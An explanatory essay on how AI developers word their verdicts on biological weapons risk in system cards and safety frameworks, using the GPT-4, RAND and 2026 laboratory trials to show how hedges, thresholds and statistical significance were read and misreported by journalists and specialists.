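# How AI developers word their verdicts on biological weapons risk, and how readers have understood them

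## How a biology verdict is reached and what its wording contains

A system card is the safety report that an AI developer publishes with a new large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. It describes how the developer's staff tested the model, what they found and what they did about it before release. Several companies test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they usually state their conclusion, or verdict, in a sentence or two. The verdict nearly always contains a hedge, a word or phrase that limits how strongly the company makes its claim. For instance, the verdict on GPT-4 in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was "at most a mild uplift".

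A company reaches a verdict by comparing its model with a threshold, a capability level that triggers stronger safeguards. Each company sets its own thresholds in a policy document, generally called a framework. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and according to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with such a document. The wording now has some legal force in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what a court would count as a violation.

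### From test results to a published sentence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest account of how a verdict is reached. The company's staff begin with automated tests on five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They run these on a version of the model that rarely refuses a question, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test they set a score in advance, the "indicative threshold", at which the model may have reached the capability level. The score is a proxy because nobody makes a weapon in these tests.

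The staff then compile the results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI appointed by company leadership. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert consultation or a laboratory study. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so test scores inform it but do not settle it. The panel's recommendation goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and can also decide without the panel. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI then publishes the scope of the testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where it considers them necessary.

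OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a web-research tool, is a typical product of this process under the company's earlier framework. Staff used "indicators" to translate test results into possible risk levels. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed them and classified the tool as medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Such a card gives readers the scores and the conclusion, but only the company's own summary of how it weighed the evidence.

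The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also undertaken to publish Risk Reports on its deployed models every three to six months, and to have outside experts review them in certain circumstances. It said when announcing this that none of its current models yet required outside review. In April 2026 it gave the power to approve the reviewers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Such checks are uncommon. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit.

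### How the frameworks word their thresholds

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative, called the baseline. A novice is a person with only basic technical training. The thresholds combine these terms with a word for the size of the effect, and companies have changed the combination several times.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A Low model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. A Medium model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to people who were already experts. A High model gave such assistance to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. OpenAI called its estimates of these levels speculative. In 2025 it removed Low and Medium and redefined High as providing "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to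 novices, meaning help they would not otherwise have had. High no longer includes novel threats, though Critical still covers the highly dangerous ones.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced states. Its 2026 policy has a threshold called CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons. As quoted in *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes, CB-1 keeps the phrase "significantly help" but applies only to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

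| Threshold | Size of effect | Actor | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, 2023 | "meaningfully improved assistance" | Anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course | Existing resources such as textbooks and search engines, named only at the lower levels | Creating a CBRN threat |
| OpenAI, High, 2025 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Novice" actors: anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
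| Anthropic, October 2024 | "significantly help" | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees | None in the sentence | Creating or obtaining CBRN weapons, and deploying them |
| Anthropic, added March 2025 | "substantially uplift" | Moderately resourced state programs | None in the company's summary | CBRN weapons development |
| Anthropic, CB-1, 2026 | "significantly help" | People with basic technical backgrounds | None in the sentence | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential |

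None of these wordings defines "meaningful", "significantly" or "substantially" with a number. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds across the industry often rest on similar terms, such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. They concluded that such vague commitments make a company's decisions hard to predict. They judged companies against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of experience, and they allow that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Anthropic argues in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons do not exist, so any confident figure for the risk would lack a foundation. That is a fair objection to giving a precise probability of attack, but a weaker one to stating how large a difference in a trial would count as "significant" help.

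The word "significant" also has two meanings. In the frameworks it means large or important. In statistics, a significant result is one that would be unlikely if there were no real effect, but the effect may be small. A trivial improvement can be statistically significant in a very large trial, and a small trial can miss a big improvement. "No significant uplift" could therefore mean that the model helps only a little, or that the trial was too small to show how much it helps.

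The choice of baseline matters just as much. OpenAI fixed its baseline at the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. If the baseline had moved forward with each release, every new model would have needed to beat only its predecessor, and many small gains might never have added up to crossing the threshold. Anthropic's threshold sentence names no baseline, but in a footnote to its 2025 safeguards report the company defines harm relative to a world in which attackers had only the sorts of tools available in 2023, when chatbots were already in wide use. Search engines now display AI-written answers, so "internet only" volunteers in a trial run today have more help than OpenAI's 2021 baseline allows, and the trial will tend to understate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

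The choice between "and" and "or" in the description of the harm can also change what a threshold covers. Anthropic's October 2024 threshold concerned help to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. Its 2025 safeguards report defines the threshold as help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Read literally, the first wording requires help with both acquiring and deploying weapons, while help with any one of the three activities would meet the second. The 2025 report also uses the "and" form elsewhere, which suggests that Anthropic saw no difference between the two.

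A company's public explanations can also omit parts of a definition. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published two months after the revised framework, defines a High model in a footnote as one that "could provide meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training". The footnote omits the 2021 baseline and the words "counterfactual" and "known". A reader who saw only the footnote could reasonably conclude that a model would count as High for explaining information already available in library books.

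### The parts of a verdict

A full verdict contains six pieces of information, as in this invented example: "We have no definitive evidence that the model gives novices meaningful uplift over internet search, but as a precaution we are treating it as High." Novices are the people whose ability is at issue, internet search is the baseline, and "meaningful" is the size of effect the company was looking for. "No definitive evidence" states how sure the company is, "as a precaution" indicates what the company assumes when the evidence is unclear, and "treating it as High" is the action.

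Real verdicts rarely include all of this in one place, and the omissions are easy to miss. Without "over internet search", most people will assume their own baseline, perhaps having no help at all. The size of an effect is particularly easy to confuse with how sure the developer is of it. "Mild" describes size, while "no definitive evidence" describes certainty and is compatible with an effect of any size, including a large one that nobody has measured well.

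A company's use of strong safeguards is weak evidence about what its model can do. The company may apply them because it has found a danger or because it has failed to rule one out, depending on the standard of proof it uses.

### Rule-in and rule-out standards

Under a rule-in standard, a company applies stronger safeguards only once someone has shown that the dangerous capability is present. Under a rule-out standard, it applies them unless someone has shown that the capability is absent. The standards differ in who bears the burden of proof, which matters most when the tests are inconclusive.

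Under a rule-in standard, a company adds stronger safeguards only once it has proof that a model is dangerous, so it can release a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards while still waiting for that proof. A rule-out standard requires the stronger safeguards until the company can show they aren't needed, which can lead it to restrict a harmless model. Biologists ask many of the questions that a weapons maker would ask, so the restrictions make the model less useful to them with no gain in safety. The companies recognise this drawback. OpenAI trains its models to withhold step-by-step laboratory detail from the general public but has been developing fuller access for vetted institutions, and Anthropic exempts some users from its filters after checking them by hand.

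Read literally, the threshold sentences suggest a rule-in standard, because OpenAI's High level applies to a model that "can provide" the assistance, not to one that might. Practice has moved towards rule-out. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European rules, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report covers both models that have crossed its threshold and models for which the company has not ruled out a crossing. Claude Opus 4 was in the second group when it became the first model under Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. A precautionary classification treats a model as having crossed a threshold without finding that it has.

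The limits of the tests explain much of this shift. A model that fails a written test on fixing laboratory mistakes probably cannot coach a novice through the real work. A pass is much weaker evidence that it can, because a correct written answer does not give a beginner practical skill. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can help to rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. A failure is not conclusive either. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or additional tools may bring out more.

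A model's failure on the quick tests was reassuring, but newer models pass most of them. Anthropic calls the result a "zone of ambiguity", in which it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but the same tests don't support a strong argument that it is high. The company backed an extensive laboratory trial to get stronger evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. When the evidence is this ambiguous, the verdict depends mostly on the standard of proof. Anthropic also reports that its uncertainty weakened its case when it argued that governments and other companies should act.

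### One trial, three true statements

In an invented trial, 60 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a weapon. Thirty of them have only the internet, and 6 succeed (20%). The other 30 also have a model, and 11 succeed (37%). The second success rate is 1.83 times the first. The model's developer had decided beforehand that "meaningful" uplift would be at least a doubling.

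With so few people, luck could explain much of the gap. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The usual method works on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/11 − 1/30 + 1/6 − 1/30), or about 0.44. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval from about 0.78 to 4.32. A ratio of 1 would mean the model makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean it hinders people.

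The company could now truthfully write any of these sentences:

- "We found no significant increase in success." The interval includes 1, so the result is not statistically significant.
- "We found no definitive evidence of meaningful uplift." The interval extends well below 2, so the trial has not shown a doubling.
- "We cannot rule out meaningful uplift." The interval also extends well above 2, so the trial has not excluded a doubling either.

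Most people would take the first as good news and the third as a warning, though both rest on the same data. Given this result, a company with a rule-in standard would release the model with ordinary safeguards, while one with a rule-out standard would add the stronger ones.

A larger trial would begin to separate the statements. Keeping the same success rates and increasing only the number of people gives the following:

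| People in each group | 95% interval for the ratio | "No significant increase" | "No definitive evidence of meaningful uplift" | "Cannot rule out meaningful uplift" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.78 to 4.32 | True | True | True |
| 300 | 1.40 to 2.40 | False | True | True |
| 3,000 | 1.68 to just under 2 | False | True | False |

A trial with 300 people in each group clearly shows that the model helps, but the company could still write either of the last two sentences. The interval excludes a doubling only with about 3,000 people in each group, and then barely, because the measured ratio is so close to the company's threshold. Laboratory trials on that scale would be very hard to run. If the company had set its threshold at a 25% improvement instead, the trial with 300 people in each group would have been enough to show meaningful uplift.

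Confidence intervals in system cards also need care because many of them do not describe people's performance. In its deep research card, OpenAI calculated 95% intervals by resampling the model's repeated attempts at a fixed set of problems, and warned that this can understate the uncertainty when the set is small. Such an interval indicates how consistently the model answers those problems, but not how much a novice would gain from the answers.

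Changing the baseline can change the result in this invented example, even with the same model. If the comparison group had used an older chatbot as well as the internet, and 9 of the 30 had succeeded instead of 6, the same 11 successes with the new model would give a ratio of 1.22.

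## "At most a mild uplift": the GPT-4 study of January 2024

On 31 January 2024 OpenAI published the experiment behind the best-known early verdict. The company wrote in its summary that "GPT-4 provides at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy" and that this uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". It tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result is now of historical interest as evidence about AI. The wording is still worth studying because within two days journalists and biosecurity specialists had drawn quite different conclusions from it.

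### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, with no laboratory work. Specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific had devised the tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students with GPT-4 had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

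Graders who did not know which participants had used the model marked each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Accuracy meant including all the key steps, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how hard they found each task.

Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found no clear difference on the other three measures, and cautioned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect the length of chatbot answers, since people who search the web do not always write down everything they find.

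### Significant gains and meaningful gains

OpenAI made 50 comparisons of average scores, covering every measure and every task in both groups. Even if GPT-4 had made no difference, two or three of these would probably have passed the usual 5% test by luck. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among all the comparisons. None of the differences passed the corrected test. If the company corrected for all 50, passing required a difference so large that luck alone would produce it only once in a thousand times.

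In a footnote, however, OpenAI acknowledged that if it had assessed only total accuracy, which would have made the correction unnecessary, "this difference would be statistically significant". Whether the result counted as conclusive therefore depended on how many outcomes OpenAI was testing.

To judge whether the gains were meaningful in practice, OpenAI chose an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as its threshold for concern and counted how many people reached it. The number was higher with GPT-4 on almost every question, but again the differences were not statistically significant. A threshold of 7 gave similar results, and OpenAI described the effect on the experts' combined count as "moderately large". It chose these thresholds because scores close to 10 seemed worrying, but it had no evidence that an 8 makes an attack feasible. OpenAI said that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information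 would be dangerous, so "mild" was not based on a numerical measure of danger.

Further down the same page, in its discussion of the results, OpenAI wrote that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". That sentence could have served as a different verdict. It describes the data as fairly as the sentence in the summary does, but it reads as a warning rather than a reassurance.

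### An upper bound without a number

"At most" normally sets an upper limit. To check whether the data supported one, a reader needs the range of true gains consistent with the results, which can be roughly calculated from OpenAI's footnote. The footnote does not say which group it describes, but it is much more likely to refer to the experts' 0.88.

The experts' gain was 0.88 points, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval lies somewhere between 1.4 and 1.9 points. With 25 people in each group, a gain is significant on a one-sided 5% test if it is at least 1.68 times its standard error. The experts' gain was significant, so its standard error was at most about 0.52 (0.88 ÷ 1.68). After a correction for 50 comparisons, the gain would have had to be 3.27 times its standard error. It was smaller than that, so the standard error was at least about 0.27 (0.88 ÷ 3.27). The interval extends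 about 2.01 standard errors either side of the estimate, so its upper end is between 1.4 points (0.88 + 2.01 × 0.27) and 1.9 points (0.88 + 2.01 × 0.52).

The true gain for experts could therefore have been around one and a half to two times what OpenAI measured. Nobody had defined "mild", so a gain of nearly two points out of ten may or may not qualify.

OpenAI probably meant that it had seen a small gain, that the gain might be due to luck, and that the true effect was therefore somewhere between nothing and mild. But luck can also hide part of a larger effect, and "at most" leaves out that possibility, which is the one less favourable to the model. OpenAI itself listed as a limitation that, with 100 participants, the study could detect only "very large" effects. The data would have supported the wording "probably less than two points out of ten, for experts, on written answers".

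Even that ceiling would have held only under the experiment's conditions. Participants had five hours, worked alone and could not use GPT-4's browsing or data analysis tools. By one automated count, the model refused a request in about a tenth of the students' conversations. A determined group with more time and an unrestricted model might have gained more. But all the tasks were on paper, so the gain in anyone's ability to make a weapon could have been smaller.

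"Not large enough to be conclusive" sounds like a description of how small the uplift was, but whether a result is conclusive also depends on how many people took part. With the same average gain and spread of scores, about 90 experts in each group would have been enough to pass even the test corrected for 50 comparisons. OpenAI had kept the numbers down partly for safety, because every participant learns something about making biological weapons. That was a sensible reason, but it would have been more accurate to write that the study was too small to be conclusive, rather than the uplift.

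### The objections of Marcus and Walsh

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, criticized the footnote. He argued that a Bonferroni correction suits "fishing expeditions" in which a scientist tests many ideas and reports whichever one happens to work. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate, and a single test of that question gave a significant result. He thought the company had under-reported a real effect, probably by accident.

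He was right that the correction was too strict for that question. The 50 comparisons overlapped heavily, because the same answer was scored for both accuracy and completeness, and a Bonferroni correction does not account for overlap. It also makes real effects easier to miss, which works against OpenAI's stated aim of building a "tripwire". OpenAI wrote that missing a danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm.

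But Marcus's alternative was less clear-cut than he suggested. OpenAI had listed five measures without naming one as primary, so picking total accuracy afterwards also meant choosing with the results in view. The company also used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and are easier to pass. On the rough figures above, the lower end of the ordinary 95% interval could have been anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.3. The evidence favoured a real gain for experts but did not establish one.

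Some of Marcus's other numbers were weaker evidence. More experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and he compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it could have come out ahead on every task.

Marcus also noted that 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold on the formulation task, against 1 of the 25 without it, and suggested that the model might have made success four times as likely. If five successes were distributed at random among the 50 experts, four or more would fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Corrections for multiple comparisons are also meant to discourage singling out one task in five after seeing the results.

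Marcus's objection to the reassurance is stronger, because with only 25 people in each group, OpenAI could not show that GPT-4 was harmless. He added that even a very small effect could matter in this field, since one successful attack might be catastrophic. He also complained that OpenAI had reported neither its p-values nor the test it used. The appendix on OpenAI's page names the tests and gives p-values for the high scores, so either he overlooked this information or the company added it later.

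OpenAI does not appear to have answered Marcus in public. Two days after the study came out, the company sent the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), which repeated the verdict but changed one word. It said that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift in "biological threat creation information", where the study had said "accuracy". The new word describes the experiment better, because participants only gathered information.

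Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was mainly concerned that the verdict might overstate the results, since OpenAI had tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make a weapon. He also pointed out that the same difference in scores could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

Walsh found another problem with the scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who knew nearly the whole procedure could score like someone who knew none of it. If GPT-4 helped mostly with later steps, the results could have failed to show it.

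Walsh wrote that readers should not treat the findings as conclusive. But he introduced them by reporting that OpenAI had concluded a chatbot "did not give users an edge", a stronger claim than the company had made.

### How journalists restated the sentence

Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* opened with the statement that the model posed "at most" a slight risk, and quoted the caveat about conclusiveness further down. Its important change was to replace "uplift" with "risk". Risk also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, what other obstacles they face and how much harm they could do, so even a mild uplift can add a serious risk if it reaches enough people. OpenAI had measured none of these other factors.

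Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* quoted both hedges in full, but then mocked the company for admitting that its product made bioterrorism "a little easier", which treats the gain as established. It also reported the gain of 0.88 points as "an 8.8% increase in accuracy", but 8.8% is the gain as a share of the 10-point scale. If experts without the model had averaged 5 out of 10, a gain of 0.88 would have been an increase of nearly 18%.

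Only the experts in the GPT-4 groups had the unrestricted version, though both outlets gave the impression that everyone in those groups did. A reader misled by this would take the students' gain of 0.25 as the most that GPT-4 could offer a beginner, even though refusals had held some of those students back.

Semafor's headline, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024), also presented an inconclusive result as a small positive finding. The article kept "at most" but left out the caveat that the result was not conclusive.

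VentureBeat quoted the verdict accurately, including its internet baseline, and mentioned that the finding was inconclusive. But it also said the researchers had concluded that GPT-4 "does not pose a substantial risk", which OpenAI had not written. It reported that only the students' accuracy had improved, although the experts' gain was more than three times as large.

The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave the most reassuring account of the study. Its item, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, claimed that GPT-4 was "no more risky than online search". The body correctly reported that the gains were not statistically significant, but then welcomed the study as evidence that GPT-4 was "no more likely than web search" to help build a weapon. Marcus had warned against this error. The best estimate of the gain was 0.88 points, and its lack of statistical significance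 does not show that the true gain is zero.

| Outlet | Main claim | "At most" | "Not large enough to be conclusive" | Comparison with the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | "little risk" | Kept in the opening sentence, lost in the headline | Quoted in the body | Only in the description of the experiment |
| Gizmodo | "only makes it a little easier" | Quoted in the body | Quoted in the body | Kept in the body |
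| Semafor | "only makes it slightly easier" | Kept in the body, lost in the headline | Lost | Lost |
| VentureBeat | "does not pose a substantial risk" | Quoted | Kept in paraphrase | Kept |
| The Batch | "no more risky than online search" | Lost | Replaced by "not statistically significant" | Kept |

OpenAI's wording made both kinds of mistake easy. "This uplift" implies that there was an uplift, and Gizmodo and Semafor read it that way. "Not large enough to be conclusive" implies that the uplift was too small to matter, which is roughly how The Batch read it.

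The word "significant" caused similar trouble among specialists. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), writing to NIST for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, stated that current models "do not seem to significantly increase biological risk". They cited OpenAI's study and a similar one by the research organisation RAND, neither of which had found a *statistically* significant difference in people's scores on paper exercises. In the letter, "significantly" describes a real-world risk and most naturally means "by much". The slip is easy to make because the same word has both meanings. SecureBio had no obvious reason to play down the danger, since it was urging the government to test AI models more thoroughly.

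### RAND's "no statistically significant difference"

The RAND study came out a few days before OpenAI's. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three people play the part of attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored every plan from 1 to 9.

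Plans from the teams with chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. This means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about 64% of the time. The researchers accurately reported "no statistically significant difference", but in the same key finding they made the much larger claim that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier".

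The published t-value of −0.49 implies a standard error of about 0.45. With 12 teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the chatbots could have made the plans noticeably worse or somewhat better.

RAND's broader claim rests more on the finding that no plan in the experiment, with or without a chatbot, was good enough to carry out. But this finding also has several possible explanations. Mouton and colleagues listed three: their participants may not have been skilled enough to imitate real attackers, the design of the exercise may have held them back, or planning a biological attack may be very hard. They acknowledged that the first two could produce a null result "regardless of the existence of an LLM threat capability". One of the chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the comparison partly measured its safeguards.

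Differences between the teams mattered more than the chatbots did. A team added late, with long experience of chatbots, produced the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24, but its members owed their success on the biology mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. Two teams with little knowledge of either biology or chatbots scored 2.12 and 1.25, even with a model's help. Because scores varied so much and only four teams used the internet alone, a modest effect from the chatbots would have been very hard to detect.

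Descriptions of the result soon omitted its qualifications. According to Walsh, RAND's final report and press release stated that large language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might be an overstatement because the teams had only written plans. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum shared the study under the title *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* and called it a "negative result". But finding "no statistically significant difference" with 12 teams does not establish that chatbots have no effect.

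In a comment that DailyAI quoted, Mouton did warn that later models might succeed where the current ones had failed, but he treated the result for current models as settled.

When OpenAI's study appeared a week later, the same outlet presented it as a reversal. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) said that RAND had concluded a chatbot "probably couldn't" help, and that there might now be reason for caution "after all". Both results are compatible with a small benefit, so they do not conflict. OpenAI suggested that its larger sample and unrestricted model might explain why it saw signs of one.

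### A laboratory trial with an explicit bound

The same problem arose with a much larger experiment two years later. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Half could use the internet but no AI tools, while the others could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

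The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Taken alone, this result suggests that AI had no effect or slightly hindered people, but the rest of the data look different.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
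|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, only those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five tasks together | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The main outcome carries little information because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so "no significant difference" was the most likely result even if the models had helped that much.

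Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all. They also found that people with AI models had got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. They devised the combined analysis after the trial, knowing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test fixed beforehand, but it is still a better guide to the likely effect than nine successes among 153 people.

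As with the invented trial, several summaries of these results are true. "AI did not significantly increase success" is true of the main outcome, and "AI probably helped a little" is a fair account of the combined estimate. The researchers put both in their abstract: the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". Quoting only the first half gives the impression that the trial showed AI to be useless in the laboratory. "Did not substantially increase" is also a little too strong, because neither interval excludes a doubling.

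Hong and colleagues, however, gave a numerical upper bound and a level of confidence, both of which "at most a mild uplift" had lacked. They stated that their estimate probably rules out an effect larger than 2.62 times on a typical task, so a reader can decide whether two and a half times as many successes would be tolerable. The bound applies to novices using mid-2025 models on separate tasks, with the materials and equipment already in place. The researchers warned against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since newer models make fewer errors in biology and novices are likely to become better at getting help from them.

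## "On the cusp": verdicts that a threshold is near

Unlike its verdict on GPT-4 a year earlier, OpenAI's verdict on its deep research tool was partly about future models. In the tool's system card, dated 25 February 2025, OpenAI rated it Medium for chemical and biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The company added that several of its tests showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" produce known biological threats, and that such help would take them over the High threshold. It expected rapid progress to continue and models "to cross this threshold in the near future".

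Crossing the threshold could have affected OpenAI's business, because under the framework then in force the company could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with its safeguards in place.

### A finding and a forecast in one phrase

"On the cusp" means both that the models are close to the threshold and that they are about to cross it. The first claim is a finding about models OpenAI had tested, but the second is a forecast that test scores alone cannot support. If progress had stalled in March 2025, the models would have stayed just as close to the threshold without crossing it. OpenAI was therefore also assuming that capabilities would keep rising quickly.

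People can check a forecast only if they know what is supposed to happen, by when and how likely it is. "In the near future" has no date, so the forecast could count as correct whether a model crossed the threshold after five months or after two years. "Expect" could mean anything from slightly more likely than not to almost certain, and OpenAI named no test result that would count as crossing the threshold. It could have written, for example, that it saw a 70% chance of finding a model to be High before the end of 2025. One such forecast can't prove a forecaster right or wrong, but anyone could have recorded the outcome when the year ended and compared it with the company's other forecasts.

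OpenAI also had unusual control over whether its forecast came true, since its own staff and executives decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. In April 2025, less than two months after the forecast, it rewrote the threshold, dropping novel threats and adding the 2021 baseline. The deep research card had already described High in terms of novices and known threats, so the two versions are close, but which version of the threshold OpenAI had expected models to cross is not entirely clear.

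OpenAI also did not make clear whose models the forecast covered. It wrote "our models" in the finding but only "models" in the forecast, so on a literal reading, a competitor's model could have made the forecast come true.

A vague warning may still be worth giving, because safeguards take time to build and a company that waits until it can name a date may warn people too late. OpenAI used its warning to announce more investment in safeguards and harder tests, and to urge others to improve physical security for materials that could contribute to a biological threat. But those others have to decide how much to spend and how soon. A laboratory supplier would respond differently to a danger expected within six months than to one expected within five years, and "the near future" could describe either.

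### The scores behind the warning

OpenAI did not say which of its tests put the models on the cusp, and the scores it published were mixed. A version of deep research without the final safety training scored 62% on 350 questions from SecureBio about fixing virology experiments, above the average human score. The best deep research score on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures was 28%, while the median scientist with a doctorate scored 42%. Deep research scored up to 72% on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up only by working in a field. That was above the 63% needed to match an expert at the 80th percentile, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%.

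The virology result can't explain the timing of OpenAI's warning, because every model in the comparison beat the human average, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier. The shortfall on laboratory procedures is probably real. With 108 questions, luck in the choice of questions could move a score of 28% by about 8.5 points either way (1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 108)), less than the 14-point gap to the median scientist.

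None of these tests involved novices. OpenAI asked a group of experts who had made limited use of the model, and they judged that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. That judgment leaves open whether the model met the High threshold, which concerned meaningful help, because a model can help a novice a good deal without fully enabling them.

In the same card, OpenAI also used the threshold's word "meaningful" to compare models. In the framework, the word describes the amount of help to a person that makes a model High. In the card, OpenAI called the score of 62% on a multiple-choice test "a meaningful uplift of 21 % over GPT-4o". It also reported that outside experts saw "a meaningful uplift over o1", an earlier model, in reasoning about novel threats, although none of the 31 scenarios they analysed reached High. Someone who searched the card for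 "meaningful uplift" would therefore find it twice, even though OpenAI's verdict was that the models did not yet provide it to novices.

Even the figure of 21% is ambiguous. If OpenAI meant percentage points, GPT-4o scored 41%. If it meant 21% more correct answers, GPT-4o scored about 51%. The first reading is more likely, because elsewhere in the card OpenAI described the difference between 68% and 72% as a "4% uplift".

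### How "expect" reached the news

OpenAI repeated the warning in its blog post of 18 June 2025: "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology." It no longer said its models were on the cusp, and it replaced "in the near future" with "upcoming", which is no more precise. The company added that its current models, including o3, remained below High. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, so the finished model was still below the threshold nearly four months after the first warning.

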